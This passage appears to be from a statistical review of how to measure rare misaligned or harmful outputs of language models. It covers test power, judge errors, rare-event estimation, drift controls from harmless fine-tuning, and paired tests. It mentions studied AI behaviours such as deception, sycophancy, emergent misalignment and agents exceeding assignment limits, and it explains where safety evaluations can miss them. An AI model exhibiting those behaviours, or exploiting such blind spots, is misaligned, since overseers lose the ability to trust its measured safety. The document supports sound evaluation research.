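The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite, so these results are little evidence of the suites' quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to all eight suites. Two of the suites do not measure how often a model produces harmful text. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is multiple-choice. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites would have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate.

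A suite too small to compare two models may still be large enough to put a useful upper bound on one model's harm rate. Kaur calls it false certification when a model with an unacceptable harm rate happens to give no harmful answers on a suite. If the true rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the probability of this below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If the true rate is 0.1%, it needs almost 3,000, more than any of them has. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59.4% of the time.

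Readers can do these calculations only if they know the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one binary harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur also measures the evidence in a clean result with a likelihood ratio. Let p_u be an unacceptable rate and p_s a lower, acceptable one. The probability of n harmless answers is (1 − p_u)^n under the first and (1 − p_s)^n under the second, so the ratio is

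Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

A likelihood ratio (Λ) of 1 means that the result does not favour either rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ gives the odds after the evaluation. If all 300 answers are harmless, Λ is 0.22 for an unacceptable rate of 1% and a lower rate of 0.5%, which favours the lower rate by 4.5 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would give the lower rate a probability of 82%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.2 to 1.

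Extending the calculation to a few misaligned answers shows how the meaning of one event depends on the rates under comparison:

| Misaligned answers of 300 | 1% or 0.5%? | 0.1% or 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 to 1 for 0.5% | 1.2 to 1 for 0.05% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 for 0.5% | 1.7 to 1 for 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.1 to 1 for 0.5% | 3.4 to 1 for 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.8 to 1 for 1% | 6.9 to 1 for 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.6 to 1 for 1% | 13.8 to 1 for 0.1% |

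In the middle column, one misaligned answer is evidence for the lower rate because three would be expected at a rate of 1%. In the right-hand column, fewer than one would be expected at either rate, and a single misaligned answer is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean sample is for the lower. Kaur derives the higher rate at which the two results carry equal weight. It is about 0.23% for 300 answers when the lower rate is half the higher.

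Kaur argues from this that a clean sample can be more informative than an observed failure, for example with 520 prompts and an upper rate of 1%. That is mathematically correct, but in that example both results favour the safer hypothesis, and the clean sample favours it more strongly. It would be wrong to conclude that a clean sample could outweigh a failure that favoured the less safe hypothesis.

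The strength of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the acceptable and upper rates are considered equally likely at the start, Kaur's rule requires the evidence to favour safety by 100 to 1. When the acceptable rate is half the upper rate, this takes 915 clean answers at an upper rate of 1%, about 9,200 at 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. The number needed also depends on the acceptable rate. If that rate were zero instead of 0.5%, 300 clean answers would favour it over 1% by about 20 to 1.

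### Testing whether two rates are equal

With 300 answers per arm, Fisher's test has an 8% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0%. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not that difference exists, and it does not show that the two rates are equal. Even a comparison of 0 of 300 with 0 of 300, which has a p-value of 1, is compatible with a difference of about a percentage point in either direction.

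In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference between the arms that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so the researcher needs evidence against a difference that large to conclude that the arms are equivalent. The researcher computes a confidence interval for the difference and declares the arms equivalent if the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

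If two arms each have 0 misaligned samples out of 300, the 95% Newcombe interval for the difference in their rates is about −1.3 to +1.3 percentage points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 1 point. However, the usual equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, because it consists of two one-sided tests that each allow a 5% error. That interval is about −0.9 to +0.9 points, so the same data would pass. An exact calculation supports this, because if the true rates were 1% and 0%, both arms would have no misaligned samples only 4.9% of the time. A paper that claims equivalence near such a boundary needs to state which interval it used.

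The test would no longer pass if either arm had even one misaligned answer. Two models with a true misalignment rate of 0.1% would both give samples with no misaligned answers 55% of the time, but at a true rate of 0.5% this would happen only 5% of the time. For two models with a true rate of 1%, reliably showing that their rates are within 1 percentage point of each other takes about 1,700 answers per arm, and showing that they are within half a point takes about 6,800.

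A developer often needs only to show that a new version is not much worse than the old one. A non-inferiority test, the kind used in the antibiotic trials mentioned earlier, checks only whether the new version is worse by more than the margin. If both true rates are 1% and the margin is 1 percentage point, the test needs about 1,200 answers per arm for 80% power. In either test, the margin has to come from a judgement about harm made before the results are known, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to pass.

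### More samples and cheaper comparisons

Collecting more answers is the simplest way to lower the floor. Fisher's test can detect a rate of 1% against zero with about 790 answers per arm, and a rate of 0.1% with about 7,900. Eventually, collecting enough answers becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that with a limit of 100,000 prompts, finding no misaligned answers cannot favour a halved rate over the original rate by even 2 to 1 if the original is below about 0.0014%.

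Comparing two versions of a model may not require a judge to score every answer, because identical answers to the same prompt contribute nothing to the difference between the versions. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method that uses this fact. The method draws an answer from the original model and reuses it for the updated model with a probability that depends on how likely each model is to produce it. If the method rejects the answer, it draws a replacement from the part of the updated model's distribution that the original does not cover. Each model's answers still follow its own distribution, but many pairs match exactly and need no score.

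In three training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method cut the combined cost of generating and scoring answers by 46 to 51% at the same precision. The experiments concerned average scores from 1 to 10, so the saving for rare misaligned answers could differ. The method also needs the probability each model assigns to a complete answer, which outside researchers often cannot obtain for closed models.

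### Prompts that elicit the behaviour more often

Choosing prompts that elicit misalignment more often can reduce the required sample far more than switching to a comparison that needs fewer answers. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues with mixtures of insecure code and chat data, misalignment rates were below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with a prompt resembling the training context. Fisher's test needs about 2,000 answers per arm to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from zero, compared with about 35 for a rate of 22.3%.

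The gain depends on how well the prompts separate the hypotheses. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable, so one failed campaign favours the acceptable hypothesis by 9 to 1. Ordinary prompts that elicit harm 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence. If the campaign instead succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence about which kind was being tested.

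Kaur therefore recommends testing the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the harmful capability. The unit of counting also matters, because a hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the last answer, make up one campaign rather than a hundred independent trials.

A rate of 22.3% on targeted prompts that imitate the training data shows that the behaviour occurs under those conditions, but it is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see it. Comparing two arms on such prompts is still useful if those conditions matter in their own right.

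### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Rare-event methods are designed to estimate small rates without waiting for enough events to occur in ordinary samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be 1% even if the one answer sampled for the prompt was harmless.

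For each elicitation probability p, they compute the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then look at S(ψ), the share of prompts with a score above ψ, and assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the most dangerous prompt among 100,000, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1 in 100,000 and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

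One set of tests used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They may be accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but they are far too coarse to distinguish a model with a 1% misalignment rate from one with a 0.5% rate.

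The forecast assumes that the evaluation prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line fitted to ten points still holds far beyond those points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may change their behaviour and that an evaluation may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line applies.

Estimating the elicitation probabilities can itself take a lot of compute. The probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, but many different sentences could count as "gives harmful instructions". For that behavior, the researchers sampled 100 answers per prompt and counted the harmful ones, raising the number of samples to 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced any harmful answer. The method therefore reduces the problem of zero counts but doesn't eliminate it.

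### Sampling rare answers on purpose

Importance sampling makes the rare behaviour common and then corrects for having done so. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply it to complete answers. They draw answers from a modified distribution p* that favours the behaviour, then give each answer x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / p*(x),

where p(x) is its probability under the original model. The average weight of the answers that show the behaviour, counting all others as zero, estimates the original rate. If a behaviour has a rate of 0.1% in the original model and 20% in the modified distribution, 300 independent draws would contain about 60 examples, with an average weight of 1/200.

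The modified distribution must be able to produce every kind of answer that shows the behaviour, or the estimate will leave out part of the rate. The weights also must not vary too much, because a few very large ones can dominate the estimate. Dorman and colleagues generate their samples by repeatedly cutting an answer short, writing a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the change. Successive answers resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

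Their demonstration used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and measured properties that take little compute to calculate, such as reading difficulty. For misalignment, each proposed change might need a call to the judge. They suggest guiding the sampling with a measure that correlates with the target and takes less compute, but someone would first have to find one for misalignment.

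Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead search the model's internal activations. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. At each step, it keeps the activations that pass a threshold for how close they are to producing a chosen token, makes slightly changed copies of them, and raises the threshold. Multiplying together the shares that pass each threshold gives the final probability. Six steps that each pass 10% of the activations would give one in a million.

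The researchers tested the splitting method on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using models with one, two and four layers. They could check the estimates because earlier researchers had run each model on more than four billion random inputs. Methods that searched for suitable input text often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. Another method based on activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats parts of the activations as independent. The splitting method had less overall bias but larger errors for individual tokens. It also severely underestimated some probabilities where the assumed distribution of activations did not match the real one.

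The splitting method did better than the competing method, or about equally well, when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, but the competing method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A method that tends to overestimate may well be preferable for a safety assessment. But when two models are compared, an error that differs between them could create or hide a difference.

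Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability of a single next token, which is much easier to define than a misaligned answer. They also describe work by Angell and colleagues that is closer to measuring misalignment. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original model would give them to a fixed prompt. At rates near 1%, ordinary sampling is still better because drawing 790 answers per arm requires no assumption about the tail of a distribution.

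## Floors set by judge errors and harmless fine-tuning

Collecting more answers lowers a detection floor by reducing sampling noise, but it doesn't reduce two other sources of error. The first is the judge floor, the misalignment rate that false positives alone produce. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers as misaligned, a perfectly aligned model will have a measured rate of about 1%, whether the sample has 300 answers or 30,000. The second is the drift floor, the slight shift in measured rate that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause. A larger sample measures this shift more precisely but doesn't remove it.

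### How judge errors change a rate

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a misaligned answer. Its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one, and its false-positive rate, f, is one minus the specificity. If a model's true rate is p, misaligned answers add s·p to the observed rate and harmless answers add f·(1 − p):

q = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

For a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives these observed rates:

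| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.79% | 55% |
| 5% | 4.95% | 19% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 5% |

This judge overstates rates below about 4.8% and understates higher ones. A larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain. If a model that never misbehaves gave 30,000 answers, the judge would flag about 300 of them, and the 95% interval would be roughly 0.89% to 1.12%, which excludes the true rate of zero.

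When the true misalignment rate is near zero, a judge's false positives matter much more than its misses. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four judges with human labels in a human-rights benchmark. Three of them missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, by as much as 20 to 1. A judge with that ratio could make 20 misses and one false flag on a balanced set of 100 violations and 100 acceptable answers. On 300 answers from a model with a true violation rate of 1%, the same judge would make about three false flags and 0.6 misses on average. Adding examples to the judge's instructions reduced the 20 to 1 ratio to about 5 to 1, so a measured judge floor applies only to the judge and prompt used to measure it.

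If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms, the floor cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other. A test for equal rates is still valid but has less power. True rates of 0% and 1% are measured as 1.0% and 1.79%, and detecting that gap 80% of the time takes about 3,450 answers per arm. With a perfect judge, the pooled z-test would need about 550.

Judge errors are worse when their rates differ between models. Suppose neither model ever misbehaves, but one has a blunter style after fine-tuning, and the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of its answers and 0.5% of the other model's. With about 1,550 answers per model, the experiment would show a significant difference 80% of the time. Collecting more answers would make this false result more likely.

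### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p̂ = (q − f) / (s − f).

The correction converts an observed rate of 1.79% to (1.79 − 1.00) / 0.79 = 1%, the true rate. If the judge in the running example flagged 4 answers of 300 in one arm and none in the other, the corrected rates would be 0.42% and −1.27%. A true rate can't be negative, but the second estimate is, because the correction subtracts the three false flags the judge would make on average, and in that sample it made none. For a model that never misbehaves, 42% of samples of 300 would contain fewer than three flags and give a negative estimate.

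When correcting for a judge's false positives gives a negative rate, researchers usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from scientific peer reviews as similar or not, and set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the observed share was below 3.2%, the classifier's estimated false-positive rate. The classifier got three of 94 pairs wrong in the sample behind that estimate, so the exact confidence interval for the cut-off runs from about 0.7% to 9%. Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average upwards, because it raises those estimates without lowering any that are too high.

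At higher rates, the correction can be very small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimated how many add-ons for AI agents had security vulnerabilities, and the correction only moved the figure from 26.1% to 26.5%. The researchers attribute the small change to the classifier's high specificity of 94.2%. A better explanation is that its false positives and misses cancel when about 25% of add-ons are vulnerable. If it had flagged 5% of the add-ons, the same correction would have given −1%.

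The corrected estimate has three sources of uncertainty, since q, f and s all come from samples. The delta method approximates the variance by multiplying the variance of each input by the square of its effect on the result. A small change in q changes p̂ by 1/(s − f) times as much, a change in f by −(1 − p)/(s − f), and a change in s by −p/(s − f). For n judged answers, m₀ human-checked harmless answers and m₁ human-checked misaligned ones, this gives

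Var(p̂) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more answers. The third is tiny when p is near zero because it contains p², so the number of human-checked harmless answers limits how small the standard error can get. With m₀ = 200, m₁ = 100 and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for 300 judged answers and 0.88 points for an unlimited number.

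### What calibration costs

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.5% requires testing it on about 600 harmless answers, with none flagged. If the judge flags one, the requirement rises to about 950. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of flagging none of 600 harmless answers. A study of misalignment rates around 0.1% would need a bound of 0.1% or lower, and showing a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless answers with none flagged.

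A useful calibration requires people to read at least 600 answers, as many as they would read to label both arms of 300 by hand. Calibration saves work when a laboratory uses the same judge many times, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next.

Researchers need misaligned answers to measure a judge's sensitivity, and a model that rarely misbehaves produces few of them. They can use answers from a badly misaligned model instead, but its misbehaviour may be more blatant and easier for the judge to spot.

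*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a model exactly at that limit, then lowers the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which are estimated from a calibration set. For a limit of 1% and the judge above, the converted limit is 1.79%. With 10,000 judged answers and the same calibration set of 200 harmless and 100 misaligned answers, the pass mark is about 0.62%. The judge would flag about 1.0% of answers from a model that never misbehaves, so that model would almost certainly fail. It would have an even chance of passing if people checked about 460 harmless answers instead of 200.

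Having to estimate the judge's error rates reduces statistical power. The paper calls this loss the oracle gap, and every practical method it compared had one. Its main illustration used a failure limit of 25%, where a false-positive rate of 1% hardly matters.

### Whether to correct

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan-Gladen estimate with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judged answers and the calibration set. The paper simulates a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers, at 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested, while the uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few rates. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where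 people vote for the better of two models' responses, the correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time.

Those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish 0% from 1%. If a judge flags 4 of 300 answers, and in testing it wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless answers and caught 80 of 100 misaligned ones, the recommended interval is 0% to about 3.5% after truncation. The exact interval without correction starts at 0.36%, so the four flags are evidence that the model ever misbehaves only if we ignore the judge's errors.

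Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge is more precise than people labelling the same number of answers directly. The judge's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena had an advantage there, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For the judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, their condition implies that direct human labelling has the smaller variance when the true rate is below about 2.1%, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers.

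Their case for the estimator depends on an assumption that the judge's behaviour depends only on whether an answer is truly good or bad. If so, a laboratory can calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for other models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with two different judges. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher:

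| Estimate of Gemma minus Qwen, biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Shared calibration got the direction of the difference wrong, and both of its intervals excluded zero, which made the result look certain. Calibrating each model separately removed the false certainty but gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, got the direction right but overstated the difference.

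The judges caused the sign reversal by making different errors on the two models' answers. With a shared calibration set, the corrected difference is (q₁ − q₂)/(s − f), which has the same sign as the uncorrected difference, so the correction only magnified the reversal. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f, known as Youden's J, for each model before using shared calibration. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. But this check isn't sufficient. In mathematics, where the true difference was 0.3 points and the J values were statistically compatible with each other, shared calibration still gave estimates of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with both intervals excluding zero.

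The judge's errors are probably more similar across two versions of one model than they were across Gemma and Qwen. But applying the same calibration to both versions does little to show whether two near-zero rates differ. It divides the difference and most of its standard error by the same number, and it cannot correct for a difference in the versions' false-positive rates.

PPI++ starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it using the judge's labels on the rest:

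estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample).

The weight λ falls when the judge is uninformative, so a poor judge does less damage. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed that PPI++ is also more efficient than Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues object that PPI++ becomes biased when the labelled sample has a different true rate from the answers under test, as it would if researchers had added misaligned answers to calibrate the judge. PPI++ also has little information to use when the true rate is near zero. At a true rate of 1%, an unlimited supply of labels from the example judge would make 300 human labels as informative as about 460. If those 300 include no misaligned answer, λ and the estimate are both zero.

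Some researchers report the uncorrected rate with the corrected one beside it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much. Its main result is the unadjusted rate, with a lower bound from violations that a program can verify, and it includes the Rogan-Gladen corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at Pinterest, which estimates each day how often users see prohibited content. Pinterest turns the correction on when the judge's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For 4 flags in 300 answers, that threshold is 0.13%, and showing that a judge is below it would take about 2,250 human-checked harmless answers.

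For a single model with a measured rate near zero, the correction for judge errors seems to fit better in the sensitivity analysis. There it shows readers how much of the rate could come from judge errors, without replacing a count of four with a noisier number. With 300 judged answers, 200 harmless calibration answers and a true rate of 1%, the corrected estimate is typically off by 1.3 percentage points and the uncorrected one by 1.1.

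### When the judge flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the opposite error, missing real problems, in the automated quality check of an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It compared the check's findings with those of people who reviewed the agent's conversations. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had confirmed (95% interval 6% to 55%). In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 defects. Pooled across batches, the catch rate was about 18%.

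They argue that a judged rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without human data, because the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives −f/(s − f), where s is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. This is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. They are right if nothing is known about sensitivity, but if it has a known lower limit, a zero count still bounds the true rate p because it limits the product s·p. With no flags in 300 answers, s·p is at most about 1%. The true rate could then be as high as 1.2% for a sensitivity of 80%, 5.5% for 18%, and 16% for 6%.

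The low figure is also weak evidence about how well language models recognise bad answers. The check that passed all 100 conversations used only crashes and fixed rules, not the judge's quality scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those notes caused a conversation to fail. Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents, 113 were filed under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category.

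Misalignment experiments can lose events in similar ways. A judge might identify an answer as harmful but score it 35 when the cut-off is 30, or a code filter might remove the answer first. The formulas should therefore use the sensitivity of the whole procedure, from the model's answer to the final count.

### Reading the flagged answers

When there are only a few flagged answers, a person can read them all. The running example has four, and the example judge would flag about five of 300 answers from a model with a true rate of 1%. Removing the false flags lowers the observed rate from s·p + f·(1 − p) to s·p, which eliminates the judge floor without a calibration set. The person reviewing the answers should not know which arm each one came from.

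Reading the flagged answers also catches those on the topic of the training data, which Nadaf excludes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a second automated classifier to label such answers, but when only four answers are flagged, a person can label them just as easily.

Human labels have errors too. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are rarely innocuous and usually fall close to the policy line, so two careful readers could disagree about them. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two people separately reviewed 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. Setting a written rule for borderline cases before anyone reads the flagged answers would at least keep people from changing it to suit the result.

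The main weakness of reading only the flagged answers is that it can't find misaligned answers among the 296 that the judge passed, so it can only lower a count. If the judge catches 80% of misaligned answers in one arm and 40% in the other, equal true rates will still look different after every flag has been checked. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers is of limited help, because even if 100 sampled answers are all harmless, up to 3% of the rest could still be misaligned. With only 300 answers per arm, it is often better to read all 600, which takes ten hours at a minute each.

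### Drift from harmless fine-tuning

Comparing a model to its fine-tuned version has another problem, even with a perfect judge. Training on any data changes a model, and some of those changes affect its misalignment rate. With enough answers, the difference in rates will be statistically significant even if the content of the training data did not cause it.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed to separate the two when they built a benchmark for predicting which datasets make models misaligned. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each kind, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each and sampled 20 answers per question. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that are the misaligned option, so measuring it does not require a judge.

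With 200 questions, they found that a rise of only about 0.5 percentage points could be statistically significant. They therefore count a rise only if it meets two conditions:

- A one-sided test that compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the same questions gives a p-value below 0.05.
- The average rise exceeds μ + K·σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after six harmless fine-tunes.

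The six harmless datasets each contain 1,000 factual questions and answers, on astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. To choose each model's multiplier K, the researchers split the six runs into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, computed the threshold from one group and counted false alarms in the other. They took the smallest K that kept the average false-alarm rate at or below 5%. In a further round of cross-validation, the rule's false-alarm rate was 0.76%.

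With the second condition, the comparison shows whether this dataset did more harm than ordinary training would have done. A developer deciding on a release needs to know whether the fine-tuned model is worse than the original, which the comparison shows without that condition. If harmless fine-tuning raises a model's misalignment rate by two percentage points, a study of the dataset should subtract that increase, but users are still exposed to it.

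### Filtering compared with random deletion

The same researchers tested whether their predictions could be used to clean training data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and removed the 244 that their method considered risky. As a control, they deleted 244 at random, so both versions had 756 left. Without that control, a benefit from the filter could simply be the effect of training on less data. They measured the rise in the misalignment rate over the original model, counted any fall as zero, and averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour. In percentage points, the average rises were:

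| Model | No filtering | Filtered | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

The filter did better than random deletion on the first two models and worse on GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues call the comparison mixed and do not claim that choosing the right conversations explains the reduction on every model. Another reason for caution is that, on each of the first three models, deleting random conversations moved the result further from the unfiltered one than the filter did. Some of that difference may come from having less data and some from variation between training runs.

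Counting decreases as zero also creates a small floor. If a model chose the misaligned option 10% of the time both before and after training, sampling noise alone could produce an average "rise" of up to about 0.27 points, as large as the filter's whole effect on Nemotron (0.26 points).

On Qwen3.6-27B, the misalignment rate rose by at most 0.0002 (0.02 percentage points) in every version. With 4,000 answers for each of 15 kinds of misbehaviour, that is at most 12 additional misaligned choices in 60,000. A perfect filter and a useless one would give the same result because there was almost nothing to remove. This result is evidence that the model is hard to misalign with this data, and it should not count as a tie when assessing the filter.

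### How much six runs can establish

Six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. A threshold set two standard deviations above the mean would flag 2.3% of new harmless runs if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, but it flags 6.2% on average when both are estimated from six runs. Keeping false alarms at 1% then requires a threshold about 3.6 estimated standard deviations above the mean, instead of the 2.3 that would be enough with exact values. Estimating the standard deviation to within about 20% takes around 50 harmless runs.

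A cruder rule, which doesn't assume a bell curve, is to check whether a new dataset produces a larger change than all six harmless controls. If the new dataset is equally harmless, it still has a one-in-seven (14%) chance of doing so, so exceeding all six is only modest evidence. Lowering this false-alarm rate to 5% would take 19 controls.

Chen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by choosing K from held-out runs instead of assuming a distribution. Each run also gives changes for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, but those changes come from the same fine-tuned model and tend to be correlated, and the 20 splits reuse the same six runs. Six independent runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The average over 17 models is based on much more data than the threshold for any one model, so the 0.76% supports the benchmark as a whole better than it supports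 a single verdict.

One of their checks shows how much a single run can matter. They had used the health dataset both to set the thresholds and as a test case, so they removed it and recalculated the thresholds with five runs. Eight of the 426 test labels changed, all from "no rise" to "rise". This hardly affected the accuracy of their forecasts, but it increased the number of "rise" labels by 8%, from 95 to 103. In another check, quadrupling the simulated number of answers per question raised the share of "rise" labels by only 0.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that sampling noise in the answers was not the problem, but it does not test the thresholds, which stayed fixed.

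When misalignment rates are near zero, the estimated drift floor can be exactly zero. If six harmless fine-tunes each give 0 misaligned answers out of 300, their mean and standard deviation are both zero. The threshold is then zero for any K, and a single misaligned answer in the next run would exceed it. The benchmark has a milder version of this problem. For very stable models the threshold was close to zero, and 15% of the rises that counted on datasets outside the harmless set were smaller than one percentage point. Choosing a minimum threshold in advance, such as one point, avoids this problem, and Chen and colleagues found that adding one barely changed their forecasting results.

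The choice of harmless data matters as much as the number of runs. All six datasets contain factual questions and answers written in the same way, so they only show how far a model drifts when trained on that kind of text. Casual conversation or program code might move it further. For an experiment on insecure code, the closest control is a model fine-tuned on the same coding requests with secure answers, as in the original emergent misalignment study. If a judge scores the answers, this control's measured drift also includes any change in the judge's false positives caused by fine-tuning on that kind of data, because its answers go through the same pipeline as the main experiment's.

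## Paired tests when both arms answer the same prompts

Researchers comparing a model before and after fine-tuning usually give both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are more likely than others to elicit a misaligned answer from any model, and an unpaired test treats that variation as noise. A paired test removes this noise by comparing the two versions' answers to each prompt. The benefit can be large when both versions give misaligned answers fairly often, but it disappears when one of them never does.

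### McNemar's test

Suppose arms A and B each answer the same 300 prompts once. Arm A gives 10 misaligned answers, arm B gives 18, and both give misaligned answers to 9 of the prompts.

| | B misaligned | B harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A harmless | 9 | 281 | 290 |
| Total | 18 | 282 | 300 |

The 9 prompts on which both arms misbehaved count towards both totals, so they cancel when we subtract one total from the other. The difference of 8 comes from the discordant pairs, which are the b = 1 prompt on which only arm A misbehaved and the c = 9 on which only arm B did.

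If the arms have the same true rate, b and c have the same expected value, and each discordant pair is equally likely to fall either way. The exact form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore treats the 10 discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 1 and 9 is

p = 2 · [C(10, 0) + C(10, 1)] / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 = 0.021.

The chi-squared form replaces the coin tosses with a bell curve. For b + c tosses, the difference c − b has a variance of b + c, so

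z = (c − b) / √(b + c) = 8/√10 = 2.53.

Squaring z gives a chi-squared statistic of 6.4 and a p-value of 0.011. The unpaired z-test on the same totals gives 0.12.

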